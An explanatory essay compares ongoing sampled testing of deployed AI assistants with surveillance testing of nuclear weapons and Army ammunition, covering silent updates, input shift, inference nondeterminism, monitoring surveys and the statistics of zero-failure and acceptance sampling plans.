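# Ongoing sampled testing of deployed AI systems, and the comparison with weapons stockpiles

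## What can change after an AI system is released

Surveillance testing is the repeated testing of samples from a product already in service, to find defects that have appeared since it left the factory or that earlier tests missed. Armed forces rely on it because they cannot fire every weapon to learn whether it works. In the American version for nuclear weapons, described in *Weapons surveillance* (Coggeshall, 2021), engineers inspect a sample and test some of the components to destruction, and the laboratory directors report to the president each year on the whole stockpile.

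Warheads are tested repeatedly because they age. On average, a warhead was built or last refurbished roughly 28 years ago, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, a page from NNSA, the US agency that maintains the warheads. A certificate from the 1990s is weak evidence about the condition of such a warhead today.

AI systems can change after release, although they do not corrode as warheads can. Companies rewrite a model's instructions, replace the software around it and move it to other hardware, and the public makes new kinds of requests. Some parts of weapons surveillance may carry over to AI systems, while others may depend on properties of warheads that software lacks.

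### One judgement or many

Certification is a single judgement, made before release, that a product meets its requirements. Aircraft systems must be certified before they enter service, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests something similar for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as write text. An organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot to real work. The paper also recommends testing agents again later, because their reliability can decline unnoticed as real-world conditions move away from those of the original test.

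Those later visits are surveillance. The 2004 edition of the standard ISO/IEC 17000, since replaced by a newer one, defines surveillance as a "systematic iteration of conformity assessment activities" that keeps a statement of conformity valid, as reproduced by PTB, Germany's national metrology institute. On this view, a certificate without surveillance describes only the product as it once was. The weapons laboratories do not keep the two terms separate. Sandia Lab News, the newspaper of one of the laboratories, calls the yearly review of the stockpile an "annual certification process", although much of the review's evidence comes from surveillance.

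### The parts of a deployed system

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary; software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A company that deploys such a model adds other components around it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a typical agent as a model running in a loop, surrounded by instructions, memory, tools and guardrails, and interacting with the outside world.

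A hypothetical furniture shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers and handle refunds. The shop rents the model from a provider and builds the rest of the assistant itself.

| Part | In the shop's assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, fixed in training, that turn a customer's message into scores for the next token | The provider |
| System prompt | Standing instructions at the head of every conversation, including the refund rules | The shop |
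| Settings | Controls on how the software picks each token | The shop, or the provider through its defaults |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund payment, hand-over to a human | The shop and its suppliers |
| Surrounding software | Code that fetches documents, checks the output and retries after errors | The shop |
| Hardware and serving software | The processors that run the model, and the programs that share them among customers | The provider |
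| Endpoint | The network address to which the shop sends its requests | The provider, who can put another model behind the same address |

The assistant's configuration is everything in the table that shapes its answers. Only the first row is the model in the strict sense, so a certificate that names only the model does not specify most of the configuration.

### How answers worsen while the weights stay the same

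Suppose a customer writes that a table arrived broken and asks for the money back. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy version of what happens next, with four possible actions and made-up scores: look up the order (2.5), pass the case to a human (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). The software converts scores into probabilities by the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

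where z_i is the score of action i and T is a setting called temperature. A higher temperature flattens the differences between the options. At T = 1 the assistant denies the request outright with a probability of 1.9%. At T = 2 the scores are exactly as before, but the probability of a denial is 7.9%. Out of 1,000 such messages, about 19 denials have become about 79.

A silent update is a configuration change that users are not told about, such as the provider raising its default temperature overnight. After such a change, the shop's code, system prompt and model name would all look the same as the day before. A doubled temperature is a crude example, chosen because its effect is easy to calculate. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a provider can also update the model itself or alter the infrastructure behind it, and the shop can do the same kind of damage to its own assistant by moving the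 order database or changing a date format.

The second route is a change in the mixture of requests, known as input shift, which can change the failure rate even if the configuration stays the same. Suppose the assistant correctly handles 99% of questions about delivery dates and 85% of claims about damaged goods. In spring, nine messages in ten are about delivery and the rest are damage claims, so the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%. In autumn, a supplier ships a batch of tables with bad hinges, and half of all messages become damage claims. The failure rate rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 15% = 8%, although the assistant is as accurate at each task as it was in spring.

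Input shift can also be a change in wording. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote each of their test tasks in five equivalent ways and found that some models handled the rephrased instructions much worse than others. If a shop's customers stop writing "cancel my subscription" and start writing "end my plan", its AI system may fail at a different rate, even though a human clerk would treat the two requests as the same.

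The two routes call for different tests. If the shop sent its assistant the same fifty questions every week, it might notice the new temperature. It would never notice the bad hinges, because the fifty questions would stay the same when customers started asking about something new.

### Why reliability is a rate

One prompt can yield several answers because, as the formula above shows, the software draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, so the software always takes the token with the highest score. Even then, users of commercial endpoints do not reliably get identical answers.

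Horace He measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in 8, and they diverged further after that.

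The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. With three digits of precision, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1,250, and the remaining 3.4 is lost. Servers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap their ranking. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

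This can be prevented with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 texts came out the same, though in a separate speed test they took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The fix is evidently not universal, since *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the problem in live services as well as in offline tests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports, from tests on several processors and batch sizes, that the numerical noise hardly affects tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1 and matters most for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeated runs therefore tend to differ where no token is clearly the most likely, which may include the choice between paying and refusing in a refund dispute.

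The variation is harmless in an essay on Feynman, because both birthplaces are correct. It matters more when a token triggers an action. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it. They scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. All the models had low consistency, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try. The study covered only two sets of tasks, one with just 26 items, so the exact scores are not a reliable guide to other uses. But the pattern is hard to dismiss, because it held for models from three companies and more than two years of releases.

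A single test is poor evidence of an AI assistant's reliability. An assistant that fails a certain request 20% of the time still has an 80% chance of passing a single test of it. Even if the assistant always answered the same request the same way, it would get some requests right and others wrong, and nobody can test them all. Its reliability therefore has to be stated as a failure rate for a given configuration and mixture of requests. Hydari and Iqbal accordingly advise measuring success rates and variation across runs.

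### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys how organisations monitor their AI systems after release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme.

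Their definition is broad. "Post-deployment" begins when a system goes into at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" covers any type of measurement, continuous or not, of the system and the components that interact with it directly. They divide the field into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
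- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

Surveillance testing, as the term is used for weapons, belongs mainly to the first. A sample of the shop's refund decisions would show whether the assistant still applies the rules. Graders could also check the same sample for compliance or security faults, but it would reveal little about server outages and almost nothing about effects on society.

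The survey found that practitioners agree on the need for monitoring, but that best practices, validated methods and even common terms remain "nascent". Participants raised several questions that any sampling programme has to settle: how to establish a baseline, how large a deviation should trigger a review, how to recognise that a model has gone stale, and how often to check. One asked how the statistics need to change between development and production. Others described vendors who release new features faster than customers can check them.

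These are reports of opinion and experience, and the literature review stops at June 2025. The survey cannot show how often deployed systems fail, or how many organisations have solved these problems without publishing how. It does establish that well-placed people in government, industry and research were still asking basic questions about test samples, thresholds and schedules. Weapons surveillance programmes have had to answer those questions for decades, which is the best reason to take the comparison seriously.

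### Neither logging nor waiting for complaints

A log of every conversation records what the assistant wrote and did, but not which answers were wrong. However large the log, a company that only stores conversations is not yet doing surveillance and can't calculate a failure rate. Someone has to judge the answers, and Rao and colleagues report that correct answers to judge against are often late, expensive or missing. In larger systems the log itself may be scattered across several machines and firms. Sampling makes the judging manageable, because the company can carefully grade a few hundred conversations picked at random from the log instead of grading them all.

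Complaints include users' judgements of the system, but the users who complain are not representative. One workshop participant remarked that customers ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Other users don't know that they can report a problem, or find reporting it too much trouble.

Some failures also benefit the customer, who then has little reason to report them. For example, the assistant might wrongly refuse 100 refunds in one month and wrongly pay another 100. If one in five of the refused customers complains and nobody returns money, the shop hears of 20 of the 200 failures. If wrong payments rise to 300 the next month and wrong refusals stay at 100, the shop still receives 20 complaints, although the number of failures has doubled.

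## How weapons stockpiles are tested in service

Complaints reveal even less about weapons than about AI assistants, because hardly anyone uses the weapons. The US Army tests its ammunition under a regulation, the Department of the Army's *Ammunition Stockpile Reliability Program* (2009), which justifies the testing by noting that missiles, rockets and shells "spend nearly all of their life in dormancy" but have to work on demand.

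A corroded fuze can go unnoticed for twenty years, because the shell stays in its crate until somebody fires it. A truck is driven every day, so its driver soon notices a failing gearbox. An inspector can see rust on a shell's casing, but has to set off the fuze to find out whether it works.

Firing a shell usually destroys it, so a successful firing shows only that the fired shell was sound. The Army therefore fires a few shells and judges the rest by the results, which is reasonable as long as the fired shells resemble the unfired ones.

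Unlike a stockpiled weapon, an AI assistant is in constant use, and testing leaves it intact. Its testers have plenty to test but limited time to grade the results.

### Nuclear weapons: from the random draw to the annual report

Each year the American programme draws about 11 nuclear weapons of each type at random from the stockpile, a number based on the share of defective weapons it aims to detect. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) reports 21 or 22 weapons of each type every two years. *Improvements Needed to DOE's Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Surveillance Program* (1996), from the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, reports 40 to 44 over four years. Coggeshall reported the same detection target in 2021 as the academy had, so the sample has probably stayed about that size.

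GAO describes three kinds of test, with the following yearly plan for each type of weapon.

| Test | Number per type each year | How engineers choose |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of non-nuclear systems | 7 to 9 weapons | At random from the stockpile |
| Flight tests | 2 or 3 weapons | At random from the stockpile |
| Destructive tests of key components | 1 pit, 1 secondary, 2 to 5 detonator sets, 1 or 2 gas transfer systems, 1 high-explosive system | By judgement, from the weapons already drawn |

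The pit, a metal shell containing plutonium, is where the nuclear explosion begins. The secondary is the assembly where fusion takes place, and the gas transfer system holds tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion.

Every sampled weapon first goes to the Pantex Plant near Amarillo, Texas, where technicians take it apart. According to NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), they do this in a controlled way so that they can spot anything abnormal and preserve the parts for later tests. They also take apart new weapons, which can expose manufacturing faults before the weapons age. They inspect the outside of each component by eye and the inside with imaging equipment. These inspections do no damage, so a weapon that has had no other tests can return to the stockpile.

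The non-nuclear parts of about 70% of the sampled weapons then go through laboratory tests. Engineers assemble them on a test bed and connect them to a tester, a custom-built machine that supplies the mechanical, electrical and radio signals of a real mission in the right order. They can then check whether the radar, fuze and other systems respond as required.

The other 30% are tested in flight. Technicians remove the nuclear package and build the rest of the weapon into a "joint test assembly". In its place they typically install telemetry, radio equipment that transmits measurements during the flight, and they closely match the weight and balance of the original. A bomber then drops the assembly or a missile carries it. The armed forces use their ordinary equipment, crews and procedures as far as safety allows (NNSA, 2022), so the flight tests the people and the aircraft or missile as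 well as the weapon. It also puts the weapon through launch, flight and impact or re-entry in a single run, which no laboratory bench can do.

Adding instruments to a test weapon makes it somewhat less realistic, because they take up space that nuclear parts would fill in a real weapon. NNSA therefore also flies "high-fidelity" assemblies, which are closer to the real weapon but mainly show whether the whole system worked. GAO described the same trade-off in flights of the W78 and W87 missile warheads. Warheads without telemetry moved through the air more like real ones, but engineers learned nothing specific about individual components.

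The furniture shop with the AI assistant would face a milder version of this problem. Testing refunds with real money would be expensive, but testing them with a dummy payment tool would reveal no faults in the real one.

Engineers pick one weapon of each type for destructive tests from those already drawn. The site that makes a component usually also cuts it open, so Los Alamos handles pits and detonators. Choosing by judgement lets engineers look where they expect trouble, which is sensible when they can destroy only one pit per type each year, but it means the pit is no longer a random draw. If engineers pick the weapon that worries them most, a bad result may overstate the problem in the other weapons. A good result is weak evidence however the weapon was chosen, because it comes from a single pit.

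The results feed two yearly documents. One is NNSA's Weapons Reliability Report, which military planners at US Strategic Command use, and the other is a report to the president. By law, the directors of the three weapons laboratories each assess the weapons they are responsible for, and experts from the other laboratories review the work. The commander of Strategic Command makes a separate assessment. A joint council of the defence and energy departments then writes a summary report and attaches the directors' and commander's conclusions unabridged, so a director's doubts should reach the president in the director's own words. The council sends the report to the president after both secretaries endorse it.

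In this process, the directors use the past year's surveillance data, experiments and simulations to assess whether the grounds for each weapon's existing certificate still hold. NNSA's plan states that this is "not a recertification" of the weapons. The directors completed the 28th such cycle in the 2024 fiscal year and concluded that the stockpile remained safe, secure and effective.

The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request of April 2026, describes essentially the same arrangement. It places surveillance under Stockpile Operations, the office formerly called Stockpile Sustainment, and requests 1.89 billion dollars for all of the office's work, including maintenance and replacement parts. Surveillance of a new weapon begins early. For example, NNSA planned to start sampling the W80-4, a refurbished cruise missile warhead, in the same fiscal year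 as it finished the first one.

### Army ammunition: inspect, fire, measure

The Army can test shells by firing the complete item, which nobody does with warheads. It organises these tests by lot. A lot is a set of items made or run under the same conditions, so a sample from it is informative about the rest.

Before the Army takes a new lot from a manufacturer, a crew at a range such as Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona fires a sample of it. The Army accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the results, a practice called acceptance sampling. Surveillance begins once an accepted lot goes into storage, where it may stay for decades.

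The 2009 regulation starts with inspections by civilian specialists, who check ammunition for deterioration or damage that could affect safety when it arrives at a depot and at regular intervals afterwards. They also follow up reports of unusual treatment. If a depot has flooded, for example, a specialist can propose its stock for the more demanding tests.

The Army then divides the stockpile into segments by production lot, manufacturer, storage location or climate, and live-fires a sample from the segments. The division matters because shells from one factory may age differently in a desert than in a cool bunker, and a single sample of the whole stockpile might contain very few desert shells. If one segment is only marginally reliable, the Army can test it lot by lot to see how far the problem extends. Crews fire howitzer and mortar rounds at proving grounds, which have the space and instruments.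 Hand grenades, flares and smoke devices need less of both, so crews test them at a simpler range at the Crane Army Ammunition Activity or at a test facility in Korea.

Military units also fire large rockets and guided missiles in annual practice, and the Army adds those results to its reliability data. This is the closest either programme comes to learning from ordinary use. The regulation treats practice firings as a supplement to the other tests, which is wise because the missiles a unit fires may not be typical of the stockpile.

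A test firing mostly shows whether the weapon worked, while laboratory tests produce measurements that the Army can track over time. For instance, certain propellants contain a stabiliser that keeps them safe to store but slowly runs out. Chemists periodically measure how much is left and estimate the remaining safe storage life, until the Army has disposed of all of that propellant. A falling stabiliser level gives the Army a warning years before the first failure, which a series of successful firings might not do.

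Such a curve is useful only if someone has set a limit in advance. The regulation requires the managers who develop the ammunition to decide, before soldiers receive it, how far each critical measurement can deteriorate before the ammunition can no longer do its job. Depending on later results, the Army may extend a shelf life, or restrict, repair or throw away a lot.

### Nuclear explosions were never a sampling programme

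The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945. Most of them served to develop new designs, according to the National Academy of Sciences, whereas ammunition tests check weapons already in the stockpile. Only a small fraction of the warhead designs that engineers tested were identical to designs that entered the stockpile.

In the last decade of testing, the programme exploded one weapon of a stockpile type each year in its "stockpile confidence tests". All but two of these tests used newly produced units, so they could show whether the factory had built the design correctly but nothing about ageing. There were also too few tests to estimate failure rates reliably. Even with only eight designs in the stockpile, as in 2002, one test a year would cover each design once every eight years, and a single success is weak evidence of a low failure rate.

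The United States conducted its last underground nuclear test in September 1992. President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium into law the following month, and President Clinton extended it. The United States then signed, but has not ratified, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The policy has since come under question. In 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that this department does not test nuclear weapons, and that the Department of Energy constantly tests them without nuclear explosions. They added that later government statements did not settle whether the order meant explosive tests. The budget request that followed had no line for testing nuclear weapons, although it mentioned more money for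 designing joint test assemblies, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reported that members of Congress were still raising the subject in hearings that spring, and that a Senate committee wanted a briefing on readiness for an explosive test. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions, not to test a weapon (NNSA, 2026).

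The end of explosive testing took little away from surveillance, which had never depended on it. A more serious objection is that engineers might need nuclear tests to correct defects found after deployment. During the 1980s J. W. Rosengren, an analyst writing for the US government, listed such defects as evidence for this. R. E. Kidder of the Livermore laboratory reviewed the cases. According to the academy's summary, almost all of them either needed no nuclear test to correct or arose because the developers had tested the design too little.

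"Almost all" leaves some room for Rosengren's worry. The academy also acknowledged that remade nuclear parts will differ slightly from the originals and that engineers cannot reliably calculate the effect, though it expected the effect to be small because the designs are robust. It concluded that, without explosive tests, the laboratories could not certify a new nuclear design as confidently as the existing ones, unless they went back to much simpler types. Inspection is therefore a poor substitute for explosive tests when a design is new, though it can support confidence in a design that has already passed them.

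### How the reliability figure is built

*DOE Nuclear Weapon Reliability Definition*, a white paper from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the official definition. A weapon's reliability is the probability that it achieves the specified yield (the energy of the explosion) at the target, across the expected sequence of environments from stockpile to target, throughout its lifetime, "assuming proper inputs". The environments include the cold of high altitude and the shaking of a launch. Assuming proper inputs presumably excludes cases in which the weapon never receives the correct signals from outside.

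AI systems have a counterpart to the stated conditions, but not to the assumption of proper inputs. Customers write to the furniture shop's assistant in whatever words they like, and it is expected to handle muddled messages.

Nobody can measure the probability in the definition directly, because that would take many complete nuclear missions. Engineers instead divide each type of weapon into its functional parts, estimate the reliability of each part from test data, and combine the estimates. If every part has to work and the parts fail independently, the calculation is a product:

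R = R_arming × R_firing × R_neutron generator × R_nuclear package

With made-up values of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.99 for the first three, the non-nuclear parts together have a reliability of 0.975. If a weapon contains two copies of a part but needs only one, the model multiplies their probabilities of failure instead. For example, two copies that each fail 5% of the time will both fail 0.25% of the time.

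The estimates for the non-nuclear parts rest on real data, because engineers can test those parts on a bench or in flight as often as the budget allows. These estimates are important because most of a modern weapon's roughly 6,000 components are non-nuclear, and in electronics this complex, one cheap resistor that fails can disable the whole system.

Raboin (2013), in *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, a guide for newcomers at the Livermore laboratory, explains that there are too few data to state a measured reliability for the nuclear package, and that this was true even before the ban on underground tests. In reports to the Defense Department, the laboratories instead assert a reliability of 1.0.

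In the example, multiplying by 1.0 leaves the total at 0.975. If the nuclear package failed one time in fifty, the true figure would be 0.956, but the laboratories would still report 0.975. The reported figure is therefore best read as the reliability of everything except the nuclear package. The academy reached the same conclusion in 2002.

The convention assumes that the parts that trigger and feed the nuclear package work within tolerance. Factories built the packages to tight specifications, as copies of devices that had worked in explosive tests, and inspectors check parts from randomly drawn weapons for departures from those specifications. The laboratories also calculate how far each design is from failure. These are good engineering reasons to expect very few failures, but they do not provide a measured failure rate, and no number of inspections could establish that the rate is exactly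 zero.

The yearly reliability figure also lacks a confidence level, which is the probability that a test plan would have caught a failure rate as high as the one it claims to rule out. The Defense Department received a confidence level with each figure in the early years of stockpile assessment, but the practice ended in the mid-1960s. According to Raboin, engineers were combining different kinds of data partly by judgement, and a confidence level would have reflected only the uncertainty from random sampling while seeming to reflect the uncertainty in their judgement too.

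Energy officials told GAO in 1996 that only a test finding can change the reliability figure they assign to a weapon. When tests fell behind schedule, the figures did not change, but the officials became less confident in them and could not say by how much. A reader therefore cannot tell from the figure alone how much recent testing supports it.

### What the tests found between 1958 and 1996

Over those 38 years the programme tested about 14,000 weapons, and engineers documented about 2,400 findings. GAO reports that more than half were "significant", meaning that they identified a defect (any observable anomaly) or a failure (a flaw that would stop the weapon from operating as intended). Of the 2,400 findings, 370 were "actionable", meaning that they lowered the weapon's reliability or led to some action. Of these, 118 led to retrofits or major design changes, and the other 252 led to changes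 in process or to no physical change. About 1.3% of the tests identified a failure.

The 1.3% figure pools four decades, many designs and several kinds of test, and it includes faults that engineers later corrected, so it is not the failure rate of American nuclear weapons. Most of the data is also old. The programme tested nearly 370 weapons a year on average, compared with roughly 100 a year under the mid-1990s plan. An average can also hide an unreliable type. If nine types failed in 1% of tests and a tenth failed in 4%, equal samples of all ten would give 1.3% overall.

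The 118 retrofits and design changes are better evidence that the testing was worthwhile. That is about three a year, or one for every 120 or so weapons tested. A fault found in a few sampled weapons can lead to a retrofit of the whole type, including weapons that nobody has opened.

The record is less informative about ageing than its length suggests. The academy notes that weapons were usually retired because military requirements changed, before age became a pressing problem, and that serious ageing effects were rare. The failures that Rosengren and Kidder argued about had all appeared within three years of the weapon entering the stockpile. Many of the problems that surveillance caught in those decades were therefore probably design or manufacturing flaws that the original certification had missed. Software can also be released with flaws that earlier testing missed, and sampled tests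 could find them even in an AI system that had not changed since its release.

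## How many samples are enough

The yearly sample is about 11 nuclear weapons per type, whether there are six hundred of that type or several thousand. The number comes from a short calculation that works equally well for artillery shells or an AI assistant's answers.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose that 10% of the weapons in a very large stockpile are defective. A weapon drawn at random is then sound with a probability of 0.9. Two are both sound with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and n are all sound with a probability of 0.9^n. In every other case the sample contains at least one defective weapon. For any defect fraction p, the chance of finding one is therefore

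confidence = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In a zero-failure test, a batch passes only if no sampled item fails. With a defect rate of p = 0.1, the formula gives 89.1% confidence for 21 tests and 90.2% for 22. If 22 weapons all pass, engineers can say with 90% confidence that less than 10% of the stockpile is defective.

The 90% is the chance that 22 tests would catch a stockpile that is 10% defective, not the chance that this particular stockpile is good. If every lot a factory makes is 10% defective, about one lot in ten will still pass the 22 tests by luck, and all the lots that pass will be bad.

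The formula also treats the stockpile as so large that removing a few weapons makes no difference. In a small one, each sound weapon that engineers remove makes the next draw more likely to be defective. For a population of N items, of which D are defective, the exact "hypergeometric" version multiplies n fractions:

confidence = 1 − (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

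If a stockpile has ten weapons and one is defective, testing five of them has exactly a 50% chance of finding the defective one, whereas the simple formula gives 41%. *Surveillance Metrics Sensitivity Study* (Bierbaum, Hamada and Robertson, 2011), a report from the three weapons laboratories, calculates how many tests give a 90% chance of finding at least one defect.

| Defect fraction | Tests needed, population of 500 | Tests needed, very large population |
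|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 9 |
| 10% | 22 | 22 |
| 5% | 43 | 45 |
| 1% | 184 | 230 |

The size of the population hardly matters until the sample becomes a large part of it. This is why inspecting a fixed percentage of every lot works badly, and the Army Materiel Command's *Inspection Aspects of Artillery Ammunition Design* (1966) calls the practice a fallacy. If 5% of the items are defective, a 10% sample contains at least one defective item 42% of the time in a lot of 100 and more than 99% of the time in a lot of 1,000.

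The defect fraction matters much more. According to *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items*, a paper from Sandia, 25 clean tests from a population of 500 items give 93% confidence that no more than 10% are defective, but only 23% confidence that no more than 1% are. Being certain that none are defective would require testing all 500.

Both versions of the formula assume that a test reveals any defect in the item. Bierbaum and her co-authors consider whether it does to be more an engineering question than a mathematical one, and they warn that the answer greatly affects the result. Suppose a fault appears only in the cold, and engineers run half of their tests cold. A fault in 10% of items is then as hard to detect as one in 5%, and 22 tests have a 68% chance of catching it instead of 90%. Engineers who know about the fault can count only the cold tests, but they can't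 make this correction for an unknown fault. A grader who overlooks half of an AI assistant's wrong refunds weakens a test in the same way.

### The nuclear rule and an objection to it

Weapons engineers call their sampling rule 90/90/2. They want a 90% chance of detecting, within two years, a problem that leaves only 90% of the weapons sound. For a type with at least 532 weapons, this takes 22 tests, or 11 a year. The rule is stricter while a weapon is still in production, when engineers want a 90% chance of catching a defect that affects 5% of the weapons. This takes a sample of up to 45 weapons.

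Raboin, whose Livermore guide sets out these rules, calls the "2" misleading because the 90% chance of detection builds up over two years. Testing 11 weapons in a single year gives only a 69% chance of detecting a defect present in 10% of the weapons. A programme could also test fewer weapons each year and report a higher figure by using a longer period. Testing 9 weapons a year for three years gives 27 tests and a 94% chance of detection.

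Over the same two years, the smaller programme would have tested 18 weapons and had an 85% chance of catching the defect. The apparent improvement comes entirely from allowing an extra year, during which a defective weapon might stay in service.

Raboin proposes always reporting the yearly chance of detection, along with a cumulative figure for the weapon's whole life. The yearly figure is a clear improvement, but the lifetime figure needs more care because it counts old tests as fully as recent ones. Thirty years at 11 tests a year make 330 tests, which give a 96% chance of catching a defect in 1% of a large stockpile, but only if the defect was there from the start. If a seal began to leak last year, only the last 11 tests could have found it.

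Bierbaum and colleagues suggest a window of three to five years as a compromise, because some defects develop too quickly for a longer window, while a shorter one would make the figure jump whenever a test was delayed. They also point out that one test a year for four years has only a 34% chance of catching a defect present in 10% of units.

### What fewer flight tests cost

Some weapon faults appear only in flight. Until 1992 the Department of Energy planned at least three test flights a year for each of the main weapon types. It then cut the plan for land-based missile warheads to two a year. Officials told GAO that 12 flights in four years had a 90% chance of revealing such a defect if it affected 18% of the weapons, and that with 8 flights it would have to affect 22%. They considered this an acceptable increase in risk.

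The simple formula gives 17.5% for 12 flights, which agrees with the officials' figure, but 25% for 8 flights, compared with their 22%. By that formula, 8 flights would catch a defect present in 22% of warheads only 86% of the time. The correction for a small population could explain the difference only if there were about 35 warheads of a type. The cut from 12 flights to 8 therefore probably reduced the ability to detect defects more than the officials' figures suggested.

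Some weapons did not get even the reduced number of tests. The W88, a submarine missile warhead, had only 3 of its 12 planned flights between 1992 and 1995, because the plant that prepared the warheads lacked an approved safety study. Three flights have a 90% chance of catching a defect only if it affects at least 54% of the warheads. Officials were not worried, because they had also tested many W88s that had never entered the stockpile. Those tests were good evidence about a fairly new design, but not about the effects of storage.

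### The price of a high reliability figure

A 10% defect fraction is a modest target. Engineers often want to show that a component works 999 times in 1,000, and the number of tests then grows quickly. Rearranged, the formula gives the number of clean tests for any target:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 0.001, this comes to 693 tests at 50% confidence and about 2,300 at 90%. Raboin reports that nuclear weapons engineers used to calculate reliability at 90% confidence and now use 50%.

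The choice of confidence level greatly affects the reliability an engineer can report from the same tests. After 693 tests without a failure, the engineer can report 0.999 at 50% confidence or 0.9967 at 90%, which allows more than three times as many failures. Fifty per cent is a weak standard for ruling something out, since a component that fails on average once in 1,000 uses would pass all 693 tests about half the time. The 0.999 figure is better understood as a middling estimate of reliability for a component that has never failed.

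If the 693rd test is the first to fail, Raboin's method switches to dividing failures by tests, and the estimated reliability drops from 0.999 to 0.9986. Returning to 0.999, or one failure in 1,000 tests, then takes another 307 tests without a failure.

### Good lots that fail and bad lots that pass

Zero-failure tests are hard on good products. If a buyer would be content with 1% defective, a test of 22 items still rejects such a lot 20% of the time. Many plans therefore allow a few failures in a larger sample. If a plan tests n items and accepts the lot when no more than c of them fail, the chance of acceptance is

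P(accept) = Σ (from d = 0 to c) n! / (d! (n − d)!) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

Each term in the sum is the probability of exactly d failures. An operating characteristic curve plots the sum against the lot's true failure rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* shows how to calculate one point by point. The table gives some points for two plans, one that tests 100 items and accepts up to two failures, and one that tests 42 items and accepts none.

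| True failure rate | Chance of acceptance: 100 tests, up to 2 failures | Chance of acceptance: 42 tests, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 81% |
| 1% | 92% | 66% |
| 2% | 68% | 43% |
| 3% | 42% | 28% |
| 5% | 12% | 12% |
| 8% | 1% | 3% |

If a 1% failure rate is acceptable and 5% is not, both plans protect the buyer equally well. The consumer's risk, which is the probability of accepting a bad lot, is about 12% under each plan when the failure rate is 5%. The producer's risk, which is the probability of rejecting a good lot, is 8% under the larger plan and 34% under the smaller one when the failure rate is 1%. The extra 58 tests therefore mainly benefit the seller. Neither plan reliably accepts or rejects a lot with a 2% or 3% failure rate.

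Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, two engineers in the Bell telephone system, worked out how to balance the risks of accepting bad lots and rejecting good ones with the least inspection. In an example from their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), inspectors receive lots of 1,000 pieces and must accept a lot with 3% defective pieces no more than one time in ten. When a lot fails, they inspect every remaining piece, so a larger sample can reduce the total inspection. Normal production is 0.45% defective. A sample of 75 with no failures allowed rejects 29% of normal lots, and inspectors check an average of 340 pieces per lot. A sample of 170 with two failures allowed rejects only 4%, and the average falls to 205.

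Dodge and Romig stress that they use the number of defects in a sample to decide what to do with a lot, not to estimate its quality. A company that wants to know its AI system's failure rate, not just whether the rate is tolerable, has to estimate it separately.

### From telephone parts to ammunition

Acceptance sampling was in use before the Second World War. Dodge and Romig's 1941 paper dates the concept of consumer's risk to 1924 and describes extensive use in the Bell System since then. They had published a method for single lots in 1929. The idea is often traced to the war instead, and NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* says that the US military originally applied it to bullets. The war did spread the practice, and Bell engineers helped write the military's plans, which grew into a series of standards called MIL-STD-105.

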